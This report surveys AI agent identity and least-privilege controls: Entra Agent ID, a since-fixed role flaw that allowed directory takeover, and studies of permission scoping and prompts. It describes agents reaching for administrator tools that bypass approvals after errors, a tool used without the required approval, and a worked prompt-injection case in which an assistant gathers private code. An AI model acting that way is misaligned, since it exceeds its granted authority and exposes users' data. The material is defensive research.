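An administrator can filter Entra's sign-in logs to show only agents, and open an agent's entry to see its sponsors and granted permissions. They can also disable one agent, every agent from a blueprint, or all agent identities in the company, without affecting any employee's account. If an agent instead runs on its maker's login, disabling that account also locks the maker out.

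The new identity is also harder for someone else to use. Older Copilot Studio agents use ordinary application registrations, and certain administrators can create a secret for such a registration and use it to obtain tokens in the agent's name. Microsoft says that nobody in a customer's organisation, not even an administrator, can do this with a Copilot Studio agent's new identity, because Microsoft controls the blueprint.

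Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data, logs an agent identity's requests as an application's and an agent user account's requests as a user's. Microsoft tells investigators to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to work out which requests came from agents.

A bigger limitation is that the scopes on a Copilot Studio agent's identity let it call a connector but don't themselves give it access to data such as mail or files. Makers still create the connections to that data. A help desk agent set to use maker-provided credentials would therefore appear in Entra under its own name, with its own sponsor, but apparently still query the customer database as its maker. Disabling the agent's identity should stop it, but the connection has to be revoked separately.

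### Acting for a user

Agents built on Entra Agent ID can act with the rights of whoever is using them. Microsoft explains that the user signs in to the agent's application and submits a request, and the agent exchanges the user's token for one that works only with the service it needs. The agent cannot display a consent prompt, so it must already have the permissions from its blueprint. If an employee has access to too many files, an agent acting for that employee can reach those files too, as far as its permissions allow.

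This affects Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies a company's rules before issuing a token, for instance by refusing requests from unfamiliar networks. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that rules aimed at an agent's identity don't apply when the agent acts for a user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. Rules aimed at all users don't apply to the user accounts that belong to agents. If an administrator blocks an agent with a rule aimed at its identity, the agent may still work on employees' behalf. Disabling the identity should be more reliable, since Microsoft says this prevents the agent from getting tokens.

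Microsoft also warns against blocking all agent identities at once. Doing so would break useful agents and could push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents.

### Where the rules apply and which agents have an identity

In a mid-2026 version of its Copilot Studio documentation, Microsoft said that Entra enforced the scopes and Conditional Access rules on an agent's identity only when the agent ran in Teams. Agents in other channels called connectors the older way. Administrators could see the scopes there, but Entra didn't check them when the agent ran. Simform repeated the limit around September, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has since extended enforcement to other channels.

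The connector platform still checks each call from agents outside Teams against the company's data policies. But an Entra rule that applies to an agent in Teams might not apply when customers use the same agent on a public website. Conditional Access for agents also requires Agent 365, which Simform prices at $15 per user per month, or $9,000 a month for a company with 600 users.

The list of scopes can also be incomplete. According to the same documentation, custom connectors, MCP servers and tools that call an API directly add no permissions to the agent's identity. In the demonstration Gomez examined, three agents reached business data through an MCP server, so Entra would presumably show no scope for that access.

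Many agents are missing from Entra's list altogether because they have no Agent ID.

| Kind of agent | Does it have an Entra Agent ID? |
|---|---|
| New Copilot Studio agent | Yes, automatically |
| Older Copilot Studio agent | Only after migration |
| Agent Builder agent | No |
| Agent on another platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | Only if a developer connects it |
| Coding agent running under a developer's login | Probably not, because it can work without one |

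The number of agents in the second row is falling. Microsoft at first told customers to rebuild each older agent and then decommission the original, which could leave two working copies if they forgot the last step. In September 2026, it began migrating older agents automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, some existing agents may not have sponsors yet.

Microsoft has moved its main registry of agents from Entra to Agent 365. According to Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026), administrators see all agents in Agent 365 and those with an Agent ID in Entra. The Agent 365 list is broader, but it may still have gaps. Topedia warns that companies must re-register any agents they added through the old programming interface. An agent that an employee runs from a personal login, or connects through an outside service as at Vercel, could easily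 be missing from both lists unless somebody registers it.

### A flaw in the administrator role

Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for people who manage agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the identity security company Silverfort, describes how someone with this role could take over accounts unrelated to agents. Silverfort found the flaw in February 2026, while the system was still in preview.

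In the attack, the administrator first made themselves an owner of another program's service principal, which the role should not have allowed. As an owner, they could then add a new secret to that account and sign in with it. In Silverfort's demonstration, the target account was a Global Administrator, which gave the attacker control of the whole directory.

Silverfort thinks the flaw arose because agent identities are a type of service principal, so a permission meant for agents also worked on other programs' accounts. Entra's admin pages didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so an employer might have given it to somebody who only needed to tidy up a list of agents.

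Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, and its fix had reached all customers by 9 April. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents. There is little reason to doubt Silverfort's account, since it is detailed and Microsoft paid a reward for the report. About 99% of the customer environments Silverfort examined contained at least one privileged service principal. However, few companies were using the new role, and Silverfort reports no real attack.

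Administrators can still give agents too much access in ordinary ways despite the fix. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, warns that the restrictions on what agents can receive don't cover roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Bertram adds that a blueprint's credential can work in every organisation that trusts the blueprint, so one stolen credential could affect several companies.

Microsoft has also been revising the rules on who can create agents. A setting can let any user in a company create a blueprint. In October, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) reported upcoming changes to the registration defaults and to agents' permissions.

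### NIST's draft and the missing measurements

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage, and the draft by Booth and colleagues does not settle how to apply least privilege to unpredictable agents. Agent ID does not solve this problem, because the company still has to choose an agent's scopes before it runs. One possible solution is to issue permissions for a single task.

NIST objects to running agents under a user's local login. An agent that uses its own Entra identity avoids this objection. A Copilot Studio agent whose tools still use its maker's credentials only partly avoids it, because the connected database may still record the maker as the one acting.

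Microsoft's guides to Agent ID explain its controls but give no figures on whether adopting it reduces agents' excess authority or how often they are orphaned. Silverfort's counts of agent identities and privileged accounts don't show this either.

A study of Agent ID could follow the same agents before and after adoption, including those without an Agent ID, and compare the permissions they held with those they used. It could also ask each sponsor what the agent was for. This would be a better test than counting identities without sponsors. Entra requires a sponsor when it creates an identity, so that count would fall even if no sponsor ever reviewed anything.

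## Experiments with permissions limited to the task

To issue permissions for a single task, a company has to work out what the task needs, grant only that, and withdraw it when the task ends. Researchers have begun to test parts of this process. They have also tested whether agents keep to limited permissions when broader ones are available.

### When an agent has a choice of tools

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The researchers used a language model to generate 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and education. Each scenario gives the agent a request and six simulated tools. Three do the job with ordinary permissions, while the other three use more power than necessary, for example by skipping an approval step or reading extra data.

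Any one of the six tools is enough to complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because an agent would have a good reason to use a powerful tool if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count a scenario against it if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. In one example, a user asks a small model to enrol a student in a course. The first tool returns an error with a request to try again, and the model switches to an administrator's tool that enrols the student without the usual checks.

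The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to a powerful token after a credential problem.

Real tools fail less often than the ones in this experiment, so the rates mostly describe what agents do after a tool fails. In a later test without any errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios.

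### Training, instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would help by training two models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the share of scenarios in which they chose needlessly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This isn't very surprising, since enrolling a student is a harmless request whichever tool the agent uses.

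Telling models to prefer minimal permissions and to retry before using anything stronger helped somewhat, but became less effective as errors accumulated. Targeted training worked better. The researchers showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for using powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

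The measure may make that result look better than it is. It doesn't count a run as a failure if the agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Such runs even earned a small reward during training.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, separated these cases while testing a simpler remedy. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, stating its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They tested the labels alone, the earlier instruction alone, both together and neither. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, as percentages of scenarios.

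| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one after trying all three ordinary tools | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 9.6 |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly because the model used them later instead. With both remedies, the model still used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios, even though the original measure fell to 2.9%.

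Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 20% of the scenarios because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many employers would prefer that to a forced change in a personnel database, though they might expect it to try again before stopping. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%.

The labels worked because of the information they gave about access. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time didn't reduce early use on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised the rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. But two small models responded almost as strongly when the researchers replaced 30% of the access labels' values with random numbers. An attacker who could edit the labels might therefore steer an agent towards a dangerous tool.

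These rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools too early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but in 12.9% in the second. The second study ran each condition once, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs.

### Working out permissions from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, tests a way of removing an agent's unneeded permissions before it starts, so that it can't choose powerful tools the task doesn't require.

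The system begins with the permissions that the employee's department may use. A small language model reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. The system requires more confidence for riskier permissions. At the recommended setting, the threshold is 0.8 for the riskiest group, which includes reading a database, and 0.4 for the safest. Finally, fixed rules break up dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to do both.

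Noyan trained the model on 500 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and tested it on another 100. Each description came with a list of the permissions the task needed. Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31, and compared five arrangements.

| Permissions granted | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
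|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| The department's | 27.9% | 2% |
| Those the model predicted | 84.2% | 21% |
| Predicted and allowed for the department | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, with the fixed rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The permissions that remained are more informative. The average task kept permissions with a total weight of about 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary. With the department's permissions alone, the total was about 22. The model therefore removed most of the excess authority that a conventional role would have left.

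But almost a quarter of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision (the accuracy of the permissions granted) to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission but granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at a similar setting.

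The study did not measure how often the limits would block misuse, because all the tasks were legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who could alter a task description might cause the model to grant too many permissions. The test also compared lists of permissions without running any agents, so some of the 23 tasks might have succeeded anyway if the agent had found another method or asked for help.

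The fixed rules added nothing while the model was working. Noyan applied them directly to each department's permissions to see whether they would help if an attacker got past the model. The rules reduced three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. In the analytics department, 28 tasks lost web access because the department could also read uploaded files, although none of those tasks needed to read any. Noyan recommends applying such rules only when an agent actually tries to use both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

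A better model wouldn't fix all of the errors. Permission to read a database accounted for about a third of the remaining unnecessary risk, partly because one permission covers both harmless and confidential records. Railway's customers had a similar problem when the only token they could get for managing domains also allowed deleting volumes.

### Asking people, or predicting their answers

An agent that lacks a permission can ask its user for it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Parkinson and colleagues, who attribute the figure to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the post, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The post promotes a feature that reduces the number of prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise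 their weaknesses.

In auto mode, a classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure, based on tests with 1,053 paid testers and other methods. Anthropic was evaluating its own product against an average user clicking through prompts, which isn't a very demanding comparison if users approve nearly everything.

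Automatic approval can also be hard for users to see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask very often or to let an AI model decide with little explanation. For example, the researchers set a tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes used it without asking, once to create a draft email. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Both companies may have changed these products since the tests in May and June.

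Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposed systems for low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and their weaknesses differed.

One proposal would learn how each user tends to answer permission requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imagined personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel service or a bank. They could always share, share but be asked again next time, refuse but be asked again next time, or never share.

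The researchers then used a language model to predict the answers from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. This part of the study covered 7,563 decisions by 181 participants and left out every answer in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again.

The predictions were correct in 85.1% of cases, about 16 percentage points better than a system that always said yes, since 69% of the decisions were to share. For users with no earlier answers, accuracy was only 66.9%. It reached 94.4% when the model was most confident, but that covered only about a quarter of the decisions, so users would still have to make the rest themselves.

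Prediction was least reliable for sensitive data and for people whose choices were inconsistent. Accuracy was 59% for payment details, compared with 100% for fitness goals. It was 49% for one participant, who shared data freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Overall, the model would have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had said never.

Even a system that perfectly predicted users' sharing decisions wouldn't achieve least privilege, because people often share more than a task needs. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would share the unneeded data without asking the user.

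### Elastic least privilege

Narrow permissions interrupt legitimate work, broad ones leave an agent with access it doesn't need, and people tire of deciding between them. As a compromise, Parkinson and colleagues propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent normally have very little access but be able to borrow more for short periods, at a price that rises with the risk.

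The agent's baseline is the access it has at all times, without using any of its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most access it can borrow without a change of policy. A ceiling above both prohibits certain combinations of access, however much budget remains. The main prohibited combination is exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send information outside. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instructions, collect secrets and publish them.

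The system keeps a record of which of these three the agent has had since the session began, even after the agent gives back the permission involved. Otherwise an agent could read a secret, return the right to read it, and then ask for the right to publish.

Borrowed permissions have a cost for every minute the agent keeps them:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

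The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to the forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

With one of the three elements present, s is 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. With two, it is 3. A third would make s infinite, so the system refuses the request. Adding a risky permission therefore also raises the price of every permission the agent has already borrowed.

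The factor h discourages repeated requests. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25, which then halves every 30 minutes. The system fixes h for each permission when granting that permission.

The agent borrows permissions against a budget that refills steadily. Each permission has a time limit of 60 minutes divided by its weight, so the agent can borrow read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes. Access returns to the baseline when the time runs out, the agent gives the permission back early, or the budget reaches zero. A separate credential service enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

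The agent can see these prices while it plans. Software can compare a price for every action, which an employee might find exhausting.

### The GitHub example

Parkinson and colleagues apply the formulas to a coding assistant whose user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones, A and D. The assistant's baseline lets it read the issues in A and D. Anyone can write these issues, so every session starts with untrusted input and s is 1.5. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and proposing changes to them. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

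At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in A. The assistant borrows the right to read A's code, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, it has found the fault and needs permission to write. Writing to a public repository sends information outside, so s rises to 3. The earlier request raises h for the new permission to 1.22. The combined rate for both permissions is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After another six minutes, the assistant finishes and returns both.

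| Minutes | Borrowed permissions | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read A's code | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write A's code | 14 | 84 |

The whole job comes to 93 units. If the assistant had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 240 units, at 12 a minute, and the assistant would have had write permission for more than three times as long.

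Later, the user asks for a summary of the issues in D. One issue contains an attacker's instruction to collect and publish the user's private code, and the assistant obeys. From minute 92, it borrows the right to read one more private repository every minute. The session now includes untrusted input and sensitive data, so s is 3. The charge for the first repository is 3.5 units a minute. By the eighth, repeated requests have raised the total to 49.3.

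At minute 96, the assistant tries to publish by proposing a change to D. That would complete the forbidden combination, so the system refuses. At minute 100, it asks for a ninth private repository, but with that added the budget wouldn't last the required ten minutes. The system sends the owner a single request, which grows to cover 22 repositories, and the owner can see that the task was only to summarise issues. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and all eight permissions end. The assistant tries to publish again at minute 125 and fails, because the session has already included private data.

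The budget didn't keep the assistant out of the private code. The assistant had access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them. Only the ceiling stopped it from publishing the code, and an ordinary rule without prices could do the same. The prices also limit how much an attacker can reach and make the attack easier for the owner to notice.

This proposal has not been evaluated. Its numbers are illustrative, and its short simulation doesn't show how a real assistant would behave. The later tests of tool labels included visible costs but no budget, time limits or ceiling. Their results suggest that some models would respond to the prices, but that the prices alone wouldn't be enough.

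The proposal's guarantees, like Ibrahim and Li's access checks, fail if the agent finds a key in a file. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. Some useful jobs need the forbidden combination, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading comments from strangers. The owner would have to approve an exception for those.

### From single tasks to months of use

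Most of these experiments cover one short task at a time, so they provide little evidence about the accumulation rule, in which authority grows because additions outpace removals. Each of Yang and colleagues' scenarios starts afresh and ends within five turns. The results suggest that agents will sometimes use excess authority, especially after an error, but don't show how agents acquire it.

In principle, Noyan's system could better prevent permissions from accumulating. It works out permissions anew for each task, so nothing carries over if the company withdraws the credentials afterwards. An agent with a persistent identity, such as an Entra Agent ID, could still get its permissions this way. But nobody has tested the system on a sequence of tasks, and a company might respond to the 23% of tasks with missing permissions by loosening the thresholds or widening the departments' limits. Excess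 access could then accumulate in those settings.

The elastic proposal also allows an agent's access to grow gradually. An assistant that renewed its right to read A's code every hour would use about 1.6 units a minute, well below the 5 that the budget regains, so it could keep that access indefinitely. The budget limits how much an agent can borrow at once, but it does little to stop the agent from holding on to a small permission.

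For longer periods, Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the records regularly. The system proposes adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in enough of its recent tasks, and removing a baseline permission if the agent has stopped using it. The owner decides in both cases. This addresses accumulation directly because it prompts the owner to consider removals as well as additions. They warn that a series of individually reasonable additions could still leave an agent with too much access. They propose replaying past records to find out how often the system should suggest changes, but haven't done so.

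The most direct evidence about lasting access comes from Michael and Roesner, who checked whether users could take permissions back. Only 6 of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session started without the old permissions. But when the researchers reopened an old session, it still had access to the folders they had approved, and they found no way to revoke that access within the app. They could only use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall the app.
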